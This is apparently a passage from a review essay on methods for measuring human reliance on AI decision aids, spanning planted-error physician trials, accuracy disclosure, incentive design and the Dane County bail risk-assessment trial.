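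In the earlier Pakistani trial, the chatbot working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they left good advice unused. In the trial with planted errors, which the same team ran with similarly trained physicians, the participants accepted too much bad advice. A hospital that read only one of these trials could train its staff to trust the chatbot more when they should trust it less, or the reverse.

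Planted errors may also occur in different kinds of cases from a model's own errors. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore that ran both trials, physicians outperformed the chatbot in 31% of cases in the earlier trial. Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the chatbot seemed to have missed. A physician has some chance of catching such errors because she knows something the model overlooked. When a researcher inserts an error into a case the model had solved, the physician may not have that advantage.

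A trial with an unaided baseline can test whether bad advice is worse than none. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. However, the trial measured the harm from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and hospitals would try to avoid buying such a model.

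### A warning light for bad advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way to reduce the harm. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice to both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw a nudge that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

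This average has the same arithmetic problem as the first trial's, because an overall gain of 7.6 points fits different combinations of effects on sound and flawed advice. If the nudge made no difference on sound advice, it raised scores by 15.2 points on flawed advice, and would raise them by 1.5 points overall if a tenth of the advice were flawed. But a warning can also discourage people from following good advice. If the nudge raised scores by 18.2 points on flawed advice and lowered them by 3 on sound advice, the trial's average gain would still be 7.6 points, but the nudge would lower scores by 0.9 points overall if a tenth of the advice were flawed.

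The traffic light also gave physicians new evidence, since it was in effect a second opinion from three other models. A physician who heeded it may have been better informed rather than less prone to automation bias. The errors were also unusually easy for the light to detect. When researchers alter one model's answer, there is a good chance that three unaltered models will disagree with it. Other models are more likely to share a model's natural mistakes, and the light would stay green when they do.

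### What people are told about accuracy, and what they see

The nudge told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, while the researchers made half of its recommendations wrong. Earlier experiments by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, examined what people do when a model's stated accuracy differs from the accuracy they observe.

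Their participants, recruited online, predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then switch. Halfway through, they saw how accurate they and the model had been so far. One of the measures was how often people switched to the model's answer when their first answer had differed, which is the same as responsiveness.

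In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw identical predictions, but the researchers told some that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate and told others nothing. People who had heard 90% or 95% switched more often than the rest. The announced accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching until a screen halfway through showed that the model had been right 80% of the time, and 1.4% after that.

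The second experiment, with 757 people, compared announced accuracies of 60% and 90%. The announcement no longer had a detectable effect when the halfway screen showed that the model had been right only 55% of the time, but it still had one when the screen showed 100%.

The third experiment best separates changes in people's reliance from differences in the advice they received. The researchers gave 1,042 people a model that was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates. On the last 20, everyone saw the same predictions, of which 80% were right, so any difference in switching had to come from what people had learned earlier. People who had seen a more accurate model switched more, whether the researchers had announced an accuracy of 50% or 90%. A trial that plants many errors can therefore lower people's reliance on the good advice that follows.

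Results from other experiments differ on the effect of announcing a low accuracy. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which people tried to spot deceptive text, found that announcing any accuracy, even 50%, raised trust in the machine's predictions. Explaining the figure in terms of frequencies almost removed this effect. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, people who were told 60% or 70% behaved much like people who were told nothing. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that analogies could help people understand a stated accuracy without improving either the team's performance or people's reliance on the system.

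All of this assumes that people find out when the aid is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared helpful, mixed and unhelpful AI advisers in two experiments. In the first, participants received feedback, and their reliance on the different advisers diverged as feedback accumulated. In the second, psychology undergraduates worked without feedback, and their reliance did not change systematically over the trials, however bad the adviser was. When asked to judge the advisers, they showed some sensitivity to the differences but did not act on it.

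This fits Raji and Liu's low-trust model, which requires that the judge learn of the aid's errors. Experimenters' choice of feedback therefore also affects distrust. If they reveal the right answer after every case, participants will distrust a bad aid more than judges in a courtroom will.

### Do people overreact to errors?

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), as Yin and colleagues summarize it, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people stop trusting even a superior algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If that holds generally, an experimenter who lets participants see a few errors will underestimate how useful the aid could be.

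But people learn about an aid's accuracy when it errs, so relying on it less afterward isn't necessarily aversion. The reaction is a bias only if it is stronger than the errors warrant. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people tended to trust the model more when its observed accuracy was higher than their own, except when it had fallen far short of the accuracy they had been promised. That looks more like a fairly sensible rule than like people abandoning a better predictor at its first mistake.

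*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides data for measuring the size of the reaction. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 whenever it succeeded. The bidding rules rewarded people for bidding what a chance was worth to them, so someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time, and did not mind risk, should have bid $0.45.

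| Failures seen, of ten | Value of a chance at the observed success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The bids fell by only 6 cents as failures increased, while the value at the observed rate fell by 20 cents. Participants undervalued the good tool and came close to the right price for the bad one. That looks more like general caution than an overreaction to errors. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could write them as well as the person in the demonstration.

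The literature also describes a general caution toward algorithms, often under the same name. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes algorithm aversion as a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find it. People can have this kind of aversion without seeing the algorithm make an error. It calls for a different remedy in a trial than aversion caused by seeing errors, since hiding early mistakes would not help with a participant who distrusted the aid from the start.

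The kind of error may also matter, though perhaps more for what people say about an aid than for whether they use it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that looked for people near railway tracks. Its average rating was 95.0 when it missed nobody, 66.2 when it missed someone who was plausibly hard to detect, and 53.9 when the miss was implausible. Anthis and colleagues similarly expected failures on easy diagrams to lower participants' bids more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance, although failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' stated expectations of AI.

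### Errors at the start and errors at the end

An experimenter can also change when errors appear without changing their number. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label supposedly produced by an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five pictures.

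The order made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognize the errors. Among people with training in entomology, those who saw the errors first reported much lower average trust.

That average is weaker evidence of a lasting first impression than it seems, because even an unbiased person would report much higher average trust when the right labels came first. Such a person's trust would always equal the share of labels that had been right so far. With the right labels first, that share is 100% at the first three ratings and then declines to 47.5%. With the wrong labels first, it is zero for the first four ratings and then rises to 47.5%. Averaged over the eight ratings, it is about 80% in the first order and 17% in the second.

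A better test is the estimate of the system's overall accuracy that Nourani and colleagues asked for at the end, when both groups had seen the same 40 labels. Trained participants who had seen the errors first gave lower estimates than those who had seen them last. In their comments, 11 of the 27 who saw errors first said they distrusted the system regardless, and only 8 said their trust had grown. One noticed that the system had improved a lot towards the end, but by then no longer believed it.

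So early errors can leave a lasting impression on people who recognize them. The experiment doesn't show whether this changes decisions, because the participants only rated the labels. Twenty-one consecutive errors are also far more than any hospital would tolerate. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, however, describes an experiment that varied the order of right and wrong diagnostic suggestions and found no effect on whether physicians accepted later ones.

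Putting the good advice first might have the opposite effect and make people too trusting. Dratsch and colleagues used this order in the mammography experiment that Sánchez criticizes for its simulated aid. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

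These are among the largest effects in this literature, and the opening run of good advice may have contributed to them. There was no second group that met errors from the start, so the size of that contribution is unknown. The design is still reasonably realistic, because an aid that is right 98% of the time will usually begin with a long run of good advice. A trial that scatters errors evenly from the first case could miss the complacency that such a run produces.

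### When disease is common

Researchers who study how well physicians read medical images usually need an enriched case set, one in which the disease is much more common than in practice. If 5 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, a study would need 10,000 ordinary screening mammograms to include 50 cancers. Collecting 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without is far cheaper.

Enrichment changes the average in the same way planted errors do. Suppose an aid helps readers detect 8 more of every 100 cancers but also leads them to raise 2 more false alarms per 100 healthy women. In a set where half the women have cancer, the share of correct readings rises by 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 points. If 1% have cancer, it falls by 1.9 points. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for diseased and healthy patients separately, which also lets a hospital give a missed cancer more weight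 than a false alarm.

Separate reporting is enough only if readers treat each image the same way however common the disease is. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur and colleagues (2003) had 14 observers read sets of chest images in which between 2% and 28% showed a given abnormality, and found no significant effect on accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a large effect in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single session, they missed 12%.

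The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gur and colleagues measured how well readers ranked abnormal images above normal ones, which does not depend on how suspicious an image must look before a reader reports it. Evans and colleagues counted missed cancers, which do depend on that threshold. Readers who expect disease to be common may report fainter signs of it. They would then miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms, without getting any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Part of the gap between the 30% and 12% miss rates may also come from the setting, since the first reading was ordinary work and the second was a test.

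Neither experiment involved a decision aid, but their findings matter for trials that do. If an aid catches half of the cancers that readers would otherwise miss, it catches an extra 15 of every 100 cancers at the clinic's miss rate, but only 6 at the enriched session's rate. An enriched trial would then understate the aid's benefit by more than half.

Enrichment can also exaggerate how much readers will trust the aid, because it changes what a warning means. Suppose an aid flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women:

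| | Half have cancer | 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancers flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy women flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |

The model is the same in both columns. A radiologist in the enriched trial soon learns that a flag almost always means cancer, so she is right to follow it. In the clinic, eleven of every twelve flags are false, so she will probably follow them less often and may develop alert fatigue. Reporting results separately for cancers and healthy cases doesn't correct for this, because her reaction to a flag has changed. To find out how readers treat flags that are usually wrong, researchers have to show them mostly healthy patients, either in a much larger reading study or by adding test cases to ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did.

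## Experiments on tasks, participants, payment and instructions

An experiment with a realistic mix of cases can still give misleading results if participants are not doing the job the aid was built for, or have little reason to do it well. Researchers often use a simpler task than the real decision, recruit people online instead of professionals, and offer a bonus of a few cents in place of the real consequences of a mistake. Their instructions may also leave participants unsure what counts as a good decision.

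### Predicting the aid instead of using it

To find out whether people understand an aid, researchers sometimes ask them to predict its answers instead of making decisions with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this substitute task leads to the same conclusions as the real one. Their simulated aid classified photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Its answers were right 75% of the time and came with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the meal's main ingredients as an explanation.

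In the substitute task, 183 people recruited online saw the true fat content of 24 meals and predicted the aid's verdicts. In the real task, 102 other people judged the same meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the aid's verdicts with explanations, 19 saw the verdicts alone and 18 had no aid. Everyone who saw explanations saw each of the two kinds for half of the meals.

| | Predicting the aid | Judging the meal |
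|---|---|---|
| Trusted the aid with photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the aid with photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the aid erred, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the aid erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People who predicted the aid's answers preferred the photographs, while people who judged the meals preferred the ingredient lists. The prediction task, a substitute for judging meals, also did not reveal a 15-point difference in how well people resisted wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains this, because predicting the aid's answers requires studying its explanations, whereas someone judging a meal can skip a demanding explanation and accept the aid's verdict.

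Oddly, participants in the substitute task preferred the better display, while those in the real task preferred the ingredient lists, which left them more exposed to errors. The experiment is therefore at least as good an argument against relying on people's preferences as against using substitute tasks.

The two tasks also differed in pay, at $2 for about seven minutes and $5 for about ten, and participants were not randomly assigned to them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the difference in pay remains a possible one.

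Without the aid, people judged 46% of the meals correctly, no better than chance. Someone who always accepted the aid's advice would have scored 75%, and the participants who saw explanations averaged 74%. They followed a lot of wrong advice, but people who cannot do a task alone have little reason to overrule an aid that is usually right.

### Lay people in place of professionals

The main difficulty with using lay people to play judges or doctors is that they may gain more from an aid's advice than specialists would. Suppose an aid is right in 75% of cases, a lay participant in 50% and a specialist in 90%. By accepting all the advice, the lay participant gains 25 percentage points in accuracy and the specialist loses 15. Lay people who accept nearly all the advice in an experiment are therefore following a sensible policy, but specialists may behave quite differently.

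Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Such participants are suitable when similar people will use the aid. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), crowd workers judging the sentiment of texts spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on each decision, possibly because they were trying to finish quickly. Decisions this fast are realistic for people who label data, but they poorly represent how a judge considers bail.

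Experiments with only lay participants can miss an effect. When Nourani and colleagues showed insect pictures to novices and to participants trained in entomology, the order of errors made a significant difference only to the trained participants. If they had tested only novices, they might have concluded that the order was unimportant.

An effect found in lay people can also have the same direction in experts. In the experiment on cognitive forcing functions, lay people relied less on wrong advice when they had to give their own answer first. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists differed in the same direction, though that difference could be due to chance. The tasks were too different to compare the sizes of the two differences.

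An experiment with laypeople can therefore show that a bias is possible and help researchers choose which of several displays to test in an expensive trial with professionals. It can't establish whether professionals will show the bias or how large it will be.

Results also depend on who volunteers. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught more of the wrong figures than people who favoured automation. If the physicians who volunteer for a trial are keener on AI than their colleagues, the trial may overstate how readily physicians across the hospital would follow the AI's advice.

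### How pay affects checking

Checking advice takes effort, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive when it is worth it. In their model, a person either accepts the aid's answer or solves the case alone. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and solving the case has a cost in effort. She does best to accept whenever

aid's accuracy ≥ her own accuracy − effort / (reward + penalty)

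Suppose a participant is right 85% of the time and the decision aid 80%. She earns 10 cents for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, and she would give up 2 cents to avoid the effort of solving a case. Accepting the aid's answer earns her 6 cents on average. Solving the case herself earns 7 cents, but only 5 after subtracting the effort, so she accepts the less accurate answer. If the reward and penalty were $1 each, accepting would earn 60 cents and solving would earn 70, or 68 after subtracting the effort, so she would solve the case herself.

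A participant on flat pay has no financial reason to check anything, so an experiment may show more overreliance than a hospital where mistakes matter. But checking is also more of a burden on a busy ward, so a low-stakes experiment does not necessarily overestimate overreliance. The model also leaves out the common case in which a person does some of the work and combines their own judgment with the aid's advice.

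*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with AI assistance. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, most commonly for performance. Another 36 mentioned only a base payment (the review gives 41, which is inconsistent with its other totals). Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and only 12 studies discussed how the pay might have affected their results.

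The form of a bonus can matter as much as its size. Kaur and colleagues quote a scheme that paid $5 to participants whose overall accuracy exceeded 65%. If the aid were right 75% of the time, a participant who accepted all its advice would probably earn the full bonus. She would earn no more by looking for errors, but the researchers might describe her as overreliant.

Several experiments have varied the stakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had 114 people solve hard mazes with an aid that suggested an exit. Participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and they overrelied on the aid less when paid the higher rate. Because everyone worked at both rates, the contrast may have made the 1-cent mazes seem even less worth the effort. The difference in overreliance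 might have been smaller between separate groups that each knew only one rate.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a chatbot, whose advice the researchers had arranged to be wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, half of the participants had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for a right answer and losing 10 for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question:

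| | No stakes | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no chatbot | 28% | 27% |
| Correct answers, chatbot available | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer, no chatbot | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, chatbot available | 2% | 8% |
| Questions on which people asked the chatbot, of six | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The chatbot lowered accuracy by 17 points without stakes and by 11 with them, so an experiment with flat pay would have found about 50% more harm. Stakes did not restore people's willingness to admit ignorance, which the chatbot reduced by 30 points in one case and 33 in the other. In an earlier experiment, the researchers explained the stakes only once, at the start. The chatbot then lowered accuracy by 18 points without stakes and 16 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may need to be reminded of a bonus for it to have much effect.

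Paying participants for accuracy does not always reduce overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not reduce it, and raised unaided raters' scores only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. One form of assistance significantly improved accuracy without the bonus but not with it. Whether a study finds that an aid helps could therefore depend on how participants are paid, although the aid's effect may not have been much smaller with the bonus.

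Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of a performance bonus either, but extra effort did have an effect. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. Hospitals sometimes require a written reason when a physician overrides an aid. A trial that drops this requirement to save time will probably understate how often physicians accept bad advice in daily work.

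In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), participants overrelied on a diagnostic aid more when the stakes were higher. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures made of blocks. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer over aided diagnoses but was no more accurate overall, and it gave more wrong answers when the aid was wrong.

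Johnson's result is hard to attribute to the bonuses, which gave the high-stakes group more reason to question the aid. The aid was right on 70% of the cases. The low-stakes bonus shrank as accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, so accepting all the aid's advice would have earned roughly two thirds of it. The high-stakes bonus required at least 75% accuracy, so accepting all the advice would have earned nothing. The frightening description may have made people doubt themselves, or the difference between the groups may be due to chance. It fell just short of significance (p = 0.054) among cases where the participant had first been right and the aid was wrong.

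One reason for these mixed results may be that payment makes people try harder, which helps only if they can find the error. Anyone can check a suggested exit by tracing the path through the maze. Johnson suggests that the block creatures were complex enough to make people unsure of their own judgments, so further thought may have led them back to the aid. This can't explain all the results, because a figure in a company table is also fairly easy to check, yet Beck and colleagues' bonus made no consistent difference.

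### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy, a bonus for solving cases oneself. They gave 180 people up to five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the aid's answer and confidence, then clicked either to accept the answer or to solve the case themselves. A baseline group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Two other groups earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus a bonus if they had clicked "solve". For one group, the bonus was 3 pence and available on every photograph. For the other, it was 6 pence and available only where the aid's confidence was low.

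| | Baseline | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the aid was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the aid's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Clicked "solve", then gave the aid's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonus on every photograph cut reliance, as measured by clicks, by about three quarters. But many participants had only changed which button they pressed. Some wrote that they chose "solve" to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the aid. Two correct answers will match even without copying, but the increase in matches over the baseline suggests a good deal of copying.

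Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as highly significant and conclude that the targeted bonus improved decisions. But the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce them. The experiment is much stronger evidence that pay can distort a measure of reliance than that pay can improve decisions.

Researchers who cannot reproduce the stakes of a courtroom can randomly vary participants' pay and see whether the aid's measured effect changes. Kaur and colleagues cite one such test in the speed-dating experiments, where Yin and colleagues found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust. They tried only small amounts, so the result does not show whether larger stakes would matter.

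### Questions and instructions that change behaviour

A question added for measurement can change the result. In Marcoccia and colleagues' first two experiments, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. In the third experiment, participants had to rate their confidence after each response, and without stakes they declined only 17%. When the researchers dropped the rating, the figure rose to 32%, and then to 35% in the final experiment.

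Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence rating encouraged people to guess. If so, the rating also changed the chatbot's apparent effect. The chatbot reduced the rate of declining to answer by 16 points in the experiment with the rating and by 30 in the next one. Other features also changed between these experiments, so a proper test would assign the confidence rating at random.

Buçinca and colleagues came across a similar problem when they asked 11 people to do the meal task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the substitute task, although these participants were judging the meals themselves. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely. But most were graduate students, and there was no silent group for comparison, so their backgrounds could also explain the difference.

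Participants may also do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who joins a study of "AI assistance" may think she is supposed to use it. If the instructions warn her to watch for mistakes, she may suspect a trick and reject good advice. Thinking aloud and rating one's confidence could create such expectations, but they could also change behaviour by making people think harder, so neither finding is clear evidence of a demand effect.

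To measure how much a researcher's expectations influence participants, a study could tell one random group that the researchers expect the aid to help and another that they expect it to mislead, keep the advice and pay identical, and compare how much each group relies on the aid. A simpler precaution is to hide the connection between parts of a study. Beck and colleagues surveyed attitudes to AI a week before the main task and presented the two as unrelated, to make the survey less likely to influence how people treated the suggestions.

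### When participants cannot work out the best decision

Participants who have to guess the purpose of a task may give answers that are sensible for the task they imagine but wrong for the one the researcher scores. Hullman and colleagues hold that researchers can call such answers biased only if they told participants the possible states of the world, the available actions, what each action pays in each state, and enough about how the information on screen relates to those states.

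They use the example of deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. Suppose participants know these payoffs and know that the aid is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. Nobody tells them how common delays are. One participant assumes that half of all flights are delayed, but in the experiment only a tenth are. The aid then predicts a delay:

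| | If half of flights are delayed | If a tenth are delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this flight is delayed | 80% | 31% |
| Average payoff from booking | −$0.70 | +$0.04 |
| Average payoff from not booking | +$0.54 | −$0.10 |

Given her assumption, she should follow the warning and not book. A researcher who knows the true rate will find that she rejected many good flights because of false warnings, and may report overreliance. But she made the best decision she could with the information she had, and one more sentence in the instructions would have changed that decision.

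If the participant knew the rate of delays and still refused to book, the researcher could look for the source of her error. She might have misread the display, failed to combine the warning with the rate, or drawn the right conclusion but picked the wrong action. She might also have misunderstood the instructions, which Hullman and colleagues point out is always a possible explanation.

The same argument applies to the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues write that sensible delegation cannot explain why people stopped declining to answer, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation was sensible depends on what participants could know. With 10 cents to win or lose, someone who thought the chatbot had an 80% chance of being right would expect to gain 6 cents by following it and nothing by declining. The three leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried often answered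 these questions correctly, apart from the hardest one, so people used to such models had some reason to expect good advice. The experiment shows that wrong advice strongly affects behaviour, but not that the people who followed it were unreasonable.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had right answers and participants faced uncertainty, so the standard applied, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions:

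| Did participants have enough information to work out the best decision? | Studies, of 39 |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, but only in some conditions | 3 |
| Unclear from the publication | 4 |
| No | 25 |

Only 7 of the 39 studies definitely judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid a flat amount. Some studies gave participants enough information, but it was misleading, most often because researchers told them how accurate the aid had been on other data and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

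Some researchers leave payoffs and probabilities out of an experiment to make it more realistic, since a judge isn't given a table of payoffs or told exactly how often similar defendants commit new crimes. But Jessica Hullman argues in a blog post that people in an experiment generally have different goals and beliefs than they would in the real situation. A judge may weigh public safety, a defendant's job and her own reputation, while an online volunteer playing a judge may wonder which answer the researcher will mark as correct. If the goal is left vague, participants will guess at it in different ways, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mix of decisions to resemble what happens in court.

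That reply is strong against claims that people are biased, and against vague laboratory tasks in general. It is weaker against an experiment that only estimates how an aid changes decisions. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show such an effect even when participants have too little information for researchers to judge their reasoning. If a court will never tell its judges how often the aid is wrong, an experiment in which participants are told may be better at detecting biased reasoning but worse at predicting how the aid will affect decisions in that court.

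## Field trials: a judge in Wisconsin, and trials that randomize clinicians

Field trials avoid many of the problems of laboratory tasks because professionals decide real cases. But researchers still have to choose who sees the aid and on which cases. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk assessment for about half the people who came to court. Other trials have assigned each clinician, hospital or college adviser to one condition for the whole trial.

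### The Dane County trial

At a short first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. Most of the published analyses call the commissioner a judge. A person given a signature bond signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, while a person given cash bail must deposit money to go free.

The aid is the Public Safety Assessment. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. It uses age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

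From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival and nobody else knew which numbers were pending, so this worked much like a coin toss. The final report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), notes that both lawyers could see the assessment too. The measured effect therefore includes any change in what the lawyers argued.

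In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues analysed the first 12 months of cases, keeping only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases. Raji and Liu say a single judge decided these cases. Danser and colleagues and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refer to commissioners in the plural when describing the whole trial, so more than one person may have decided the later cases.

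The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of unaided cases and 25.6% of aided ones. That looks as if the aid made no difference. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the aid's recommendation and found that agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0:

| | Without the aid (943 cases) | With the aid (948 cases) |
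|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail against a recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Signature bond against recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |

The aid seems to have made some decisions harsher and others milder, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Without the aid, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases. The judge's responsiveness was therefore about 5.6/30.1, or 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.32. The aid recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the unaided cases, about 11 points more often than the judge imposed it, so a responsiveness of 0.19 would raise the judge's use of cash bail by only about 2 points (0.19 × 11). The trial's estimate of that effect has a standard error of 2 points, so a judge who followed the aid a little might still produce a result near zero.

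Averages can also miss a change in how consistent decisions are. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report to the county, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less in aided cases than in unaided ones. They described this change as strong and the shift towards the recommendations as mild.

### More agreement without better decisions

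Greater agreement helps only if the recommendations are good. That is hard to judge because nobody learns what people who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) solve part of this problem in the published version of their paper by comparing the two groups as a whole. Case numbers decided who was in which group, so about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives more of those people signature bonds when the aid is available, unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount.

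The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper show how this works:

| Share of all cases | Without the aid | With the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |

Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by 0.7 points and mistaken signature bonds by 1.1, reducing total errors by about 1.7 points after rounding. The standard error is nearly 4 points, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in the judge's accuracy, using slightly updated data and adjusting for people's backgrounds. They present the result as an illustration of their method because it covers only the interim data.

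They also estimated that unnecessary cash bail would have been substantially more common if the judge had followed every recommendation than when the judge decided alone. So if seeing the aid on every case made this judge follow it more often, the judge's decisions might get worse.

Their method assumes that the aid affects what defendants do after the hearing only through the judge's decision. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing at which the commissioner said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Hearing this might affect a defendant's later behaviour, though one remark in court is unlikely to change it much.

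The final results cover all 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. Danser and colleagues again found a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 58% received a signature bond without the aid and 45% with it. Cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, which accounts for most of the difference.

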